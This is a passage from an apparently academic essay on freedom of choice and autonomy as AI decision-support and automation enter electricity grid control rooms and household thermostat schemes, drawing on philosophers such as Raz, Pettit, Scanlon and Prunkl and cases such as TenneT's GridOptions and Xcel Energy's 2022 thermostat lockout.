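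Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting principle "naive". On a grid, it implies that an operator with three remedies that would each black out a town has more freedom than an operator with two that work. The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting for this reason, arguing that the freedom a set of options gives depends on how people value those options.

Foster traced the problem to the no-choice axiom. When he replaced the other two axioms with weaker versions, freedom still depended only on the number of options, although there could now be a ceiling above which more options added nothing. A ceiling makes some sense for control room operators, who can study only a limited number of plans, but a good remedy and a useless one still count equally.

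One alternative is to judge a menu by its best option. This takes quality into account, but it makes every other option worthless, and a backup is valuable precisely because the best option may fail. Foster also describes a ranking for people who do not yet know what they will prefer. A menu gives at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, under every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good. (Foster's term is separate from the four conditions for an effective option.)

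The idea adapts well to grids, where an operator's preferences depend on which equipment works. Suppose that one menu contains three slightly different ways to use the suspect switch, and a second contains one of these and the pocket. If the switch works, the menus are about equally good, but if it sticks, only the second contains a remedy. The second menu therefore gives more effective freedom, although counting options would rank it lower. This method cannot rank two menus when each is better in a different situation, but it is probably right not to force a ranking in such cases.

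Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that the axioms conflate freedom with freedom of choice. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain either one without gaining the other. A control room operator who can only approve the recommended switching is free to carry it out but has nothing to choose between. A second operator who can only discharge the battery has no choice either, so the no-choice axiom is right to treat the two operators as equal in freedom of choice. The axiom is much less convincing as a claim about freedom, because only the first operator can relieve the line.

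The distinction also helps with options that are nearly identical. Being able to open a switch at 8:00, 8:01 or 8:02 lets an operator do more things but hardly gives them more to choose between. Pattanaik and Xu also worked on this problem later, and Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, analyses a similarity-based ranking they published in 2000.

### GridOptions as a test

GridOptions offers control room operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, which makes it a good test of these ideas. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. One of the writers is a TenneT employee who helped develop the tool, so this is partly the company's own account.

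The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have changed the flow of power. Its only remedy is to open or close couplers, which are switches that join or separate the metal bars to which a substation's lines connect. Viebahn and colleagues describe the full method as follows:

1. The program takes the forecasts of production and consumption for the next day.
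2. It calculates the load on the lines for every configuration with at most three open couplers, both with everything in service and with any one element out of service. A few rules exclude unsuitable configurations beforehand.
3. It keeps the configurations that stay within the limits for longest, and makes sure that every hour has several.
4. It combines these into plans for the whole day, looking for low line loads, few switching times, few open couplers and small steps from one configuration to the next.
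5. It groups the plans by which substations they affect and picks a few from each group. This usually leaves 20 to 30.
6. It recalculates these with a more accurate model and displays the results.

In step 4, the program draws many random sets of weights for the objectives and finds the best plans for each set. In a simplified example with invented numbers, plan A has a highest line load of 95% and switches four times, while plan B reaches 99% and switches once. Lower scores are better. If each switching counts as much as one percentage point of load, A scores 95 + 4 = 99 and B scores 99 + 1 = 100, so A wins. If switching counts double, A scores 103 and B scores 101, so B wins. By varying the weights, the program finds good plans for operators with different priorities, and nobody has to choose one set of priorities in advance.

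Operators see a table that shows, for each plan and hour, the highest line load, how many substations change and how many couplers are open. They can sort and filter the plans, look at the detailed loads and then choose. The table also includes the default plan, with all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is feasible.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as an application of "evaluative AI", which Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision-support tools recommend one answer and explain why it is right. In Miller's approach, the person chooses which possible answers to examine, and the tool provides evidence for and against each. GridOptions partly fits this description because its table shows each plan's strengths and weaknesses. But operators could not use the first version to calculate the effects of their own ideas,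 a feature that Viebahn and colleagues listed as a possible extension. This made the tool much better suited to choosing another plan than to editing one. In 2025, Koster still described its support as one-directional.

Two experiments outside grid operation give some support to Miller's approach. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people who received evidence for and against each possibility decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation with an explanation.

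They also relied less on the AI when it was wrong, though they were slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right. But weighing evidence takes more mental effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Grid operators can make that effort more easily the evening before than in the 15 minutes before a line trips.

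Viebahn and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%, and that the tool's plans were significantly better than those operators often considered. They left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article, and they do not report how often control room operators adopted, changed or rejected a plan.

In the tool's first deployment, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of plans rather than a new set each day, because of the calculation time and the risk of overloading operators. It planned to update the shortlist about once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. The program recalculated the effects of the shortlisted plans for each new day. The fixed shortlist gave operators fewer formal options but probably more effective ones, because they had time to get to know each plan.

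A later study with TenneT's data shows how badly a simple count of options can mislead. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) examined one very congested day in part of the Dutch grid. They found 163,807,652 plans that could not be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. These plans had only 83 different combinations of scores, so on average almost two million plans shared each combination.

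No operator has 163 million meaningful alternatives, but an operator may have more than 83. Two plans with the same scores can use different substations, which matters a great deal if a technician has just reported a slow switch at one of them. GridOptions preserves some of this variety by picking plans from each group of substations. In this respect, its selection is closer to Foster's effective freedom than to a count, because it keeps plans that are useful in different circumstances.

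### Who decides what is on the list

Operators choose from the list of plans, but the program's filters and search method determine which plans appear on it. Foster gives the example of Jill, who becomes a teacher after society has removed most other occupations from her options, including civil engineering, which she preferred. He calls this agenda manipulation. A grid tool's filters can have a similar effect even if its developers don't intend it.

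One such filter in GridOptions removes any configuration for the hours in which it would exceed the security limits. According to Koster, control room operators sometimes knowingly take the risk of accepting a load of 100 to 120% of the limit that applies if one element fails. If the filter is set at 100%, it can remove a simple plan that reaches 105% for one hour before an operator can judge whether the risk is worth taking. The first version of GridOptions also left out changes in plant output, so it could not offer a plan that combined a little switching with a small change in output.

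The search method also affects which options an operator sees. Groeneveld and colleagues compared their exact method with an evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeatedly combining and altering them. The best version of the evolutionary search found 9 of the 83 combinations, and none of its plans kept every line within its limit. The exact method found plans that did, including one kind that changed the configuration only once during the day. An operator who saw only the evolutionary search's plans might have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid for changes in plant output instead. The study did not test GridOptions, but GridOptions also relies on random sampling, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge is optimal only with a very large number of samples.

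Groeneveld and colleagues call the output of their exact method a "complete menu", but it is complete only for the configurations, objectives and switching limits they chose beforehand, and for a simplified model that does not check voltage. Their results come from a single day.

*Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) proposes selecting a small set of valuable grid configurations in advance, so that operators can lower generation costs without the risks of deciding on new ones in real time. This is sensible if operators lack the time to examine more configurations, but it gives whoever selects the set a large say in what operators can do later.

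The organizations that run power grids could reduce a filter's influence on operators' choices without showing them millions of plans. They could let operators see what the filter removed and why, or enter a plan of their own and have the program calculate its effects. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, suggest using several models with different sources and styles of reasoning, which would debate the possible answers and the evidence for them. This is still a research proposal. It would make operators less dependent on one program's list, but they would need time to follow the debate.

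## Autonomy of a person, of a job and of a machine

Niet and colleagues describe the loss of options as a decline of human autonomy. Engineers also call a program autonomous when it runs without supervision, and psychologists measure how much autonomy a job gives its holder. These are three different properties, and a change in the control room can increase one while reducing another. European law does little to separate them. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) notes that EU regulations often use the word although it has no agreed precise definition.

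### What personal autonomy requires

Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, defines human autonomy as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense her own. The definition has two parts. Authenticity means that her beliefs and values really are hers, not the product of manipulation or another distorting influence. Agency means that she can carry out decisions and take charge of important parts of her life, which requires certain freedoms and meaningful options.

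A control room operator can lose either part of autonomy and keep the other. Suppose a supplier earns a fee each time its program changes a plant's output, so the program's screen shows every switching remedy in an alarming red. The operator could choose switching but keeps choosing to change plant output. They still have agency, but their belief that switching is dangerous comes from the supplier's commercial interest. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* warns that algorithms can represent the interests of third parties, although people often perceive them as impartial extensions of themselves. Conversely, an operator who knows that a switch is faulty but cannot stop the program from using it has sound beliefs and no agency.

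Authenticity is hard to check from outside. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain the philosopher John Christman's test, under which a value is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection, including on how they came to hold it. They also describe an employee whose employer keeps promoting other people because she is so useful in her current job. She comes to think that the management jobs were unattractive anyway, a preference she does hold but formed because those jobs were out of reach.

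Control room operators who are content to let a program do the switching might be in her position, or they might be right that the program does it better. To apply Christman's test, someone would have to ask them whether they still endorse the arrangement once they know why the company introduced it and how much skill they have lost because of it.

The philosopher Joseph Raz put more weight on options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to plan a life, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He described two people who lack that range. One is a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as when to eat and sleep. The other is a woman who shares a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her, so every decision she makes is about staying alive.

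Automation could put a control room operator in both positions at different times. If a program handles every ordinary overload and hands back only those it cannot solve, the operator confirms routine messages for weeks and then has a few minutes to prevent a blackout. The operator no longer makes the choices in between, where there is time to weigh one reasonable remedy against another. Raz was writing about whole lives, though, and the operator is in these positions only at work.

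In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) follow Raz in holding that autonomy requires enough options, not as many as possible. By this standard, dependence on a supplier is harmless if the supplier's product leaves enough worthwhile options, but harmful if it supports only one kind of remedy.

Catriona Mackenzie, in *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014), divides autonomy into self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation. Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make choices that matter to one's life. Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that fit one's own values. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to decide and answerable for the decision, which requires self-trust and some recognition from other people.

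Self-authorisation is the easiest of these to overlook in a control room. Suppose a company requires operators to write a justification when they reject a program's recommendation, but not when they accept it. The operators keep their options and skills, but the company has implied that their judgement, rather than the program's, needs explaining. After a few such reports they may stop trusting it. A supplier can have the same effect if only its engineers can explain what the program did. Laitinen and Sahlgren also count respect from others and self-respect as parts of autonomy. They list willing deference, where a person adopts another's judgement instead of forming one, among the ways to lose it.

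Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is about freedom, not autonomy, but it has the most to offer on dependence. In Pettit's view, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take their interests into account. This holds even if nobody ever uses the power. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination.

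A supplier might have the power to change a grid program's objective in an overnight update without telling anyone, and every update in five years might have been an improvement. The company and its operators would then have lost nothing by Raz's standard, but by Pettit's the supplier would have dominated them for five years. Notice of each update, a right to refuse it and a realistic chance of changing supplier would reduce the domination, even if the program behaved exactly as before. The domination comes from the supplier rather than the program, because only people and organisations can hold arbitrary power over others.

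One can object that almost everybody is dominated by Pettit's standard, because almost everybody depends on someone who could harm them but doesn't. This is a fair reason not to treat every such case as urgent. Still, Pettit's account explains better than the others why Niet and colleagues worry about a program that a system operator neither owns nor developed, even if the program works well.

### What engineers mean by an autonomous system

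System autonomy is a machine's capacity to operate without human control. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this functional autonomy and attribute it to bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners. Programmers give a machine its fundamental goals, whereas a person can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and drop it. Prunkl notes that engineers sometimes use "autonomy" instead to mean a system's ability to learn and act on experience.

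The two engineering senses of autonomy can rank the same equipment in opposite orders. In the first sense, operating without human control, a frequency relay is more autonomous than GridOptions, TenneT's planning tool, which only makes recommendations. A trained switching policy that acts only with an operator's approval is also less autonomous than the relay in this sense, but it is more autonomous in the second sense because its behavior is learned and the relay's is not.

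Neither sense implies values or a will. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026), which is mainly about weapons, argues that using the same word for people and machines obscures a profound difference. Autonomous people give each other reasons and ask for them. Others can demand to know why a person did something, and the person can defend it or admit a mistake. If a control room operator disconnects a hospital, its director can demand an explanation from the operator, but if a relay does it, the director has to find the engineer who assigned the hospital to that relay.

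### The argument that there is no inherent trade-off

If personal autonomy and system autonomy are so different, more of one need not mean less of the other. Prunkl argues for this in roughly the following steps:

1. Human autonomy consists of authenticity and agency, so a system reduces it by damaging one of them.
2. AI can damage authenticity, for instance with personalised manipulative content, and it can also improve it, for instance by helping doctors to overcome a bias. The result depends on the system's design and on how and where people use it. It does not depend on whether the system runs without supervision.
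3. Unsupervised systems would reduce agency by their nature if handing over a task meant giving up autonomy, but it does not. Sarah, who is unusually busy, asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. Delegation that is voluntary and informed leaves her autonomy intact, and this is equally true if she delegates to a machine.
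4. Perhaps Sarah could not find the time to shop and had to depend on John. But everyone depends on other people, and on things such as fire and electricity. If autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. The important question about a dependence is whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.
5. A system can still reduce agency by impeding freedoms and opportunities that society considers fundamental. Whether it does so with or without supervision is secondary.
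6. There is therefore no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and system autonomy.

She accepts that autonomous systems can do harm, for example through automated loan decisions that can change the course of an applicant's life. She thinks the risk comes mainly from how people use the systems, the context and the unpredictability of some AI. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, agree that there is no necessary tension, and put most apparent conflicts down to features that designers could change, such as a lack of transparency. Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* likewise attributes AI's influence on people's reasoning to the choices of organisations.

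The argument is sound, but it rules out only an inherent trade-off. A program that acts without asking does take that action away from the operator. Prunkl can accept this, because autonomy is a capacity that people exercise over many actions, and losing one need not damage it. Her conclusion is also compatible with a trade-off that occurs nearly every time for other reasons. If every company that bought an unsupervised program also cut its operators' training and removed their override, the operators would be worse off, but the argument would still hold.

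She treats unpredictability as a source of risk separate from system autonomy. This is right for a relay, which is unsupervised and perfectly predictable. The two are difficult to separate in a policy that keeps learning in service, because learning from experience makes it both autonomous in the engineers' second sense and hard for people to predict.

### Keeping the power to decide what to delegate

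In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all, and reduced them to five, one of which is autonomy. They warn that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy", and they want people to restrict the autonomy of machines and be able to reverse it.

They propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. People may delegate a decision when there is an overriding reason, such as a machine doing the job better, but they must in principle be able to take it back. Their example is a pilot who turns off the autopilot and regains full control of the aircraft.

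Floridi and Cowls disagree with Prunkl less than the warning suggests. They say only that artificial autonomy "may" undermine human autonomy, which she accepts. They differ more over what to restrict. Her argument supports restricting particular harmful uses of a system, supervised or not, while theirs supports restricting the machine's independence. Applied strictly to automatic load shedding, their rule would require an override that nobody has time to use. But they ask only that delegation be reversible in principle, and a grid company can meet that demand if its engineers can change the relay settings on an ordinary working day.

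They also require that people know how the AI would act in their place when they choose to delegate to it. A company can easily know this about a relay, but it is much harder to know about a learned policy. Developers at enliteAI, for example, had to alter the weather in their simulations to discover which switching actions were fragile.

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that any delegation of decisions to an AI application should be explicit and intended, and in general not secret. A company can easily meet this standard when it buys a program that acts by itself, but is more likely to miss it when the program only recommends. If nobody has rejected a recommendation for two years, the program may in practice be making the decisions, although no one decided to delegate them.

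Taking a decision back also requires people who can still make it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the evidence on lost skills and calls it contested. The best-known field study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed experienced doctors who check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations done without AI in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and an earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI did not improve detection.

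Research on pilots is older and more relevant to control rooms. Automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to notice what was happening, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. An operator needs these skills when taking over from a program. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a hospital's radiation oncology staff, some of whom began to defer to an AI planning tool even when their experience suggested otherwise. One doctor wanted help with the grunt work, but not "at the cost of losing our instincts". These accounts from one workplace do not measure how much skill anyone lost, but they suggest that the rules can still allow staff to take back a delegated task for years after the staff have lost the ability to do so.

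### When the employer does the delegating

Sarah chose to ask John for help. In the Nordic countries, control room operators used to select manual reserves, and their employers, not the operators, chose to hand that work to an algorithm.

To bring the example closer to theirs, suppose that Sarah is the cook in a company canteen. She has always bought the ingredients, but her manager gives that task to John. Sarah has delegated nothing, so Prunkl's third step, that voluntary delegation preserves autonomy, does not apply to her. That alone does not mean she has lost her autonomy. The answer depends on the fourth and fifth steps, which concern whether her new dependence on John is legitimate and whether buying the ingredients was a freedom that anyone should consider fundamental.

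A defender of the argument could reply that Sarah consented when she took the job, since employees agree to follow reasonable instructions. That is plausible for an operator hired after the company introduced the algorithm, but less plausible for one who joined twenty years earlier in order to make such decisions.

A better reply is that the authority to select reserves never belonged to the operators. The Nordic companies had delegated it to them, and in March 2025 the companies took it back and gave it to an algorithm. On this reading, the companies did what Floridi and Cowls say people should be able to do, and the operators were subject to their decision.

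Their model leaves open whether this is acceptable, because they do not specify who should hold the power to delegate. Prunkl points this out in a footnote, noting that the "humans" could be users, operators, citizens or everyone, and that each answer leads to radically different demands on design and governance. If the humans are the managers of the Nordic companies, the change satisfies the model, since the managers made the decision and can revise it with their partners. If they are the control room operators, the change satisfies only part of the model, because the operators can intervene in the algorithm's selection but did not decide to delegate.

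This difference is easy to miss in the autopilot example, where an airline decides to buy aircraft with an autopilot and a pilot decides when to turn it off. Few people would say this violates the pilot's autonomy, although the pilot never chose the equipment. This suggests that operators can keep their autonomy without the power to adopt a program if they can effectively overrule it during the shift. Their position is still weaker than the manager's, because a manager who dislikes the program's objective can have it changed once, while an operator has to overrule the program every time.

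Laitinen and Sahlgren offer a more demanding standard. They hold that delegating a task does not compromise autonomy if the delegation is deliberate and consensual and opens up new possibilities, such as time for more meaningful work. An employer could check whether each person whose job changes gains such possibilities. It is unclear whether control room operators would, since those in Svensson's interviews foresaw both more passive work and a shift towards understanding and repairing algorithms.

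### Discretion in a job

Job discretion is the room that a role gives its holder to decide how, when and by what criteria to do the work. Breaugh (1999), in *Further investigation of the work autonomy scales*, tested a questionnaire that he had developed in 1985 to measure these three facets separately. His name for the whole is work autonomy. The Nordic change affected each facet differently:

| Facet | Manual reserves before March 2025 | Since March 2025 |
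|---|---|---|
| Method: how to do the work | Operators chose bids from a price-ranked list and activated them, mainly by telephone | The algorithm selects; operators can suspend bids and can act directly after a failure |
| Scheduling: when to do it | Operators could act ahead of an expected rise in consumption | A 15-minute cycle sets the pace, apart from direct activation between runs |
| Criteria: what counts as doing it well | Rules set the frequency band and the price order, but operators chose their own safety margin | The algorithm's objective is fixed, and operators judge for themselves only when they step in |

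The entries come from the companies' procedures, not from a survey of the operators. They show that operators lost much of their autonomy over method and scheduling but less over criteria, because they never had much say over criteria.

Breaugh's facets separate the matters a worker may decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted to know how free judges are, asked instead how far a standard binds the person deciding. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he gave the example of a sergeant ordered to pick men for a patrol. If the order is to pick the five most experienced, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because applying the standard takes judgement. (Dworkin also called discretion weak when it means only that nobody can overturn the decision.) If the order is to pick any five, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because the order sets no standard for the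 choice. Others can still criticise the sergeant for choosing carelessly.

A control room operator who is told to keep every line within its limit at the lowest reasonable cost has weak discretion. There may well be a best way to do this, and finding it is the skilled part of the job. If a program instead finds the two best plans, which have identical scores, and leaves the operator to pick one, the operator gains strong discretion but loses weak discretion, and is probably worse off. The labels are misleading here, since weak discretion is often more valuable to a skilled worker.

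The example also shows how a company could truthfully tell its staff that they are free to choose when they have little left to decide. Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, a collection of essays from Delft University of Technology, cite a related claim by the sociologist Michael Burawoy. He argued in 1979 that managers secure control over workers by giving them an "illusion of choice" in a highly restrictive environment.

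To protect workers' discretion, Albert Cherns proposed in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976) that designers of work should specify no more than is essential, which usually means stating what workers must achieve and leaving the method open. Under this rule, grid operators might be told to bring a line below its limit within 15 minutes without overloading its neighbours, but they would be given a fixed sequence of switches only if every other sequence were dangerous. The rule also suggests letting the operator on shift adjust how strongly a program like enliteAI's favours switching over changing plant output, unless something essential depends on a fixed value.

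On a shared grid, however, a great deal is essential. The Nordic operators' habit of keeping a frequency margin was a sensible use of discretion from their position, but it drew on reserves that the whole region needed. A factory team that arranges its own work rarely affects a team in another country. Cherns's rule therefore leaves control room operators less discretion than most workers, though anyone who wants to prescribe the method must still justify it.

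### Lost autonomy or a changed job

Is a control room operator who loses discretion less autonomous as a person, or do they only have a different job?

There is a good case that only the job has changed. An operator has discretion for the sake of the people who need electricity. If an operator used it to spare their own town from disconnection, the company would be right to stop them, and nobody would say it had violated their autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren use an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to show that some restrictions are too minor to count. A ban on practising one's religion is a serious restriction, but having to stop at a red light hardly affects a person's autonomy. Losing the choice of which reserves to activate at 7:45 seems closer to having to stop at a red light.

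Expectations also vary with the role. Van de Poel and colleagues give the example of a driver's licence, which people must earn before they can drive wherever they like. A control room operator's training similarly gives them the authority to issue certain instructions, but it has never included a promise that the list of instructions would stay the same. The operators Svensson interviewed at transmission system operators even said they needed more automation.

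The opposing case starts from Rubel and colleagues' distinction between local and global autonomy. They describe Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but whose employer routinely assigns her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for different ones. Ali has global autonomy, which concerns her life as a whole, but she lacks local autonomy over the circumstances of her employment. They insist that she lacks it even if she could quickly find another job.

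Most control room operators could not easily change employers and keep doing the same work. Someone who wants to go on balancing a national grid may have to emigrate to do so. This weakens the argument that operators who stay have consented. It also gives the employer some of the unchecked power that Pettit objected to, unless a union, a works council or the law restrains it.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a realm of skill or expertise, a concept that fits skilled work better than Ali's dislike of her projects. Its two components are skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and the authentic formation of values within it. An experienced operator has learned how to relieve an overload and has also come to care about things such as leaving the next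 shift some slack in the grid. A program that minimises cost may give that slack no weight. After some years of working with the program, the operator may have stopped giving it any weight too, without ever deciding that it was unimportant.

There is better evidence that automation reduces local and domain-specific autonomy than that it reduces global autonomy. When an employer automates a skilled task without asking the people who do it, they lose autonomy at work, and calling this only a new job description is evasive. Whether it damages their autonomy as persons depends on what else happens. An operator who had a say in the change, can still judge the program's actions and could leave without ruin has lost something but still directs their own life. The loss is considerably greater for an operator who had no say and whose skills are useless elsewhere. Wide discretion at work also does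 not make a person autonomous. Rubel and colleagues give the example of Bari, who may decide how to fulfil the strict duties that her family and community impose on her but could not decide to live otherwise.

A real loss of autonomy can also be justified. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat respect for autonomy as a weighty duty that weightier considerations can override, and preventing a blackout would often be one. The employer then owes the operators good reasons. Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that protecting autonomy from autonomous systems may sometimes mean narrowing people's choices while preserving their ability to give good reasons for accepting the system. Operators must be able to examine and reject those reasons, or they are merely obeying. An operator who accepts a program because the training course recommended it cannot yet give such reasons.

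Buijsman and colleagues recommend that designers specify the AI's role carefully, support reflective practice, and include "defeater mechanisms". In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to give up a belief. On a grid, this could be a note, shown beside a recommendation to operate a switch, that the switch last moved eleven months ago and was slow. In a later article, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), they argue that the design of the AI's role remains crucial even if the program shows how uncertain its output is. Teaching operators to read those uncertainties is useful, but if the role is badly designed, operators still have to compensate for it.

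### Whether a company can have autonomy

Niet and colleagues wanted to protect the autonomy of system operators, which are, strictly speaking, companies. The philosophical accounts, however, are about individual people, and Laitinen and Sahlgren explicitly leave collective autonomy aside.

A company can make decisions, and these are not always a simple sum of its members' views. Suppose three directors will buy a grid program only if it is both reliable and affordable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is reliable but too expensive, and Carla thinks it is affordable but unreliable. Two of the three consider it reliable and two consider it affordable, but two oppose buying it. If the company adopted the majority view on every question, it would hold that the program meets both conditions and that it should not be bought. It needs a procedure for reaching a consistent position, which will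 differ from the majority's on at least one question. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that organisations can be agents in their own right.

A company can plausibly have something like agency, and even authenticity, if it acts on aims it adopted through its own procedures rather than on those of a supplier or consultant, but it has no life to lead. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that autonomy deserves respect because it is valuable in itself and part of human well-being and dignity. A system operator has neither, so its independence is worth protecting only for what it does for people, such as customers who need a reliable supply. It is clearer to call this independence, or control over its own decisions, and to keep "autonomy" for persons.

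This changes how to judge limits on a company's options. Regulators restrict what system operators may charge and whom they may refuse to connect, and hardly anyone regrets the companies' lost autonomy. A supplier's power over a company is more troubling because the supplier is not accountable to the public or, if the contract is weak, to the company. In Pettit's terms, the supplier's power is more arbitrary. A supplier that keeps a line's limits in a file only it can open likewise has more arbitrary power than the European platform for manual reserves, where the Nordic companies can at least ask for changes.

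The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. If a system operator negotiates the right to inspect and change its supplier's program, the company becomes more independent, but its control room operators may still have only a yes-or-no button. If the company gives those operators broad power to override the program, they gain discretion, but the supplier can still change the program overnight. Van de Poel and colleagues list human override and support for collective autonomy separately among seven preliminary principles for designing AI. They also want designers to let the people affected negotiate what autonomy each of them expects. Control room operators would need their own place in that negotiation, because the company negotiates with its supplier on its own behalf.

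## Meaningful choice for households whose devices the grid controls

Households own many of the flexible assets that system operators want to manage. A program that turns down an air conditioner or delays a car's charging takes a decision away from the people at home. They were making that decision for themselves, whereas a control room operator chooses reserves on behalf of others.

### Three reasons for wanting a choice

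In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave three reasons why people want an outcome to depend on how they respond to alternatives.

The most obvious value of choice is instrumental, because people who choose for themselves are more likely to get what they want. A diner who orders her own food will probably enjoy it. How much choosing helps her depends on her condition, her knowledge of the cuisine, and whether a friend at the table would order better for her.

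Choices can also have what Scanlon calls demonstrative value, because they express something about the person who makes them. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself so that it reflects his feelings and the thought he gave it, even though she would be more likely to like a present she picked herself.

The last reason is symbolic. A person who isn't allowed to make a decision that adults normally make for themselves appears less competent than adults are expected to be. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon gives the example of teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes.

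For a control room operator, the instrumental reason matters most. The public wants power lines to stay within their limits, and an operator's choice is valuable if it makes that more likely, for instance because the operator knows that a switch is slow. If a program reliably does better, most of the case for leaving the choice with the operator disappears, since the flow of power through a substation doesn't need to express the operator's taste. Operators who lose the choice may still feel that their competence has been judged, but a company could hardly justify keeping a worse method for that reason while its customers suffered the blackouts.

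At home, all three reasons can apply. Only the residents know that a child is ill, or that the house will be empty until nine. Some families put up with heat to use less energy and others keep the living room cool for guests, so the temperature reflects how they want to live. Adults also expect to be able to set their own thermostats.

The symbolic reason is easy to overstate, though. A company that locks every thermostat in a scheme because a power plant has failed implies nothing about any customer's competence. An example in Boro, Lucchini and Lagos (2025), *Automating Autonomy*, is closer to what Scanlon had in mind. Citing earlier research, they report that some British energy companies aimed smart-meter pilots mainly at low-income communities. They argue that forcing a meter on such households fails to recognise them as people who can make their own decisions.

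People also disagree about how much a particular choice is worth. Some drivers regard seat-belt buzzers as a real loss of freedom, while Scanlon regards them as trivial. A rule for thousands of customers cannot follow each person's valuation, so he thinks moral argument has to use a rough common estimate. On such an estimate, what people wear and whom they live with should depend on their own choices. Control over the temperature of a home is probably almost as important, but a change of two degrees for an afternoon is closer in importance to the buzzer.

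### What makes a choice meaningful

Scanlon does not draw up a list of conditions for a meaningful choice, but his reasons for valuing choice imply at least four.

A meaningful choice needs real alternatives, because someone who gets the same result whatever they pick cannot use the choice to get what they want or to express anything. The person choosing must also understand the options. Scanlon points out that when he cannot read a menu, he may do better if someone else orders.

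A household has a meaningful choice about grid control of its devices only if it can afford to refuse. Otherwise, its answer may reflect its budget more than its wishes. In *Smart Grids and Ethics*, Hatzakis, Rodrigues and David (2019) ask whether poorer families can afford to withhold consent if consenting is the only way to get cheaper energy. They add that tenants whose landlord controls the energy supply may have no individual say.

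Finally, the choice must affect the outcome. A thermostat that accepts a new setting and then ignores it offers a choice in appearance only.

These conditions apply to a whole situation, whereas the test for an effective option (permission, access, time and knowledge) applies to a single action. A customer who can press "override" in time has an effective option, but not a meaningful choice if pressing it costs a week's food money.

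Xcel Energy, the largest electricity company in Colorado, texts customers on "Energy Action Days" to ask them to use less power between 4 and 8 p.m. Those who carry on as usual pay its higher peak price. A consumer advocate quoted in Denver7's *Xcel Energy asks customers in Colorado to cut back power use* rightly stressed that these are requests, not demands. But one customer who works from nine to five said she has to cook and do laundry during those hours. Whether she can really refuse depends on the size of her bill and her income.

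### Colorado: a voluntary scheme with a locked thermostat

Xcel's AC Rewards scheme lets the company adjust customers' smart thermostats on hot days. According to CPR News (2022), participants received a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year. In six years Xcel had adjusted the thermostats 35 times, about six times a year, and had always let households override the change. The annual payment came to roughly $4 per adjustment.

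On 30 August 2022, Xcel adjusted customers' thermostats and did not let them override the change. A power plant in Pueblo had failed unexpectedly while temperatures were above 90°F (32°C) and air conditioners were running hard. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* put the number of customers affected at 22,000, which was everyone in the scheme. Xcel had about 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, according to Boston 25 News, so the lockout affected fewer than 2% of them. Tony Talarico found the thermostat at his partner's house locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C).

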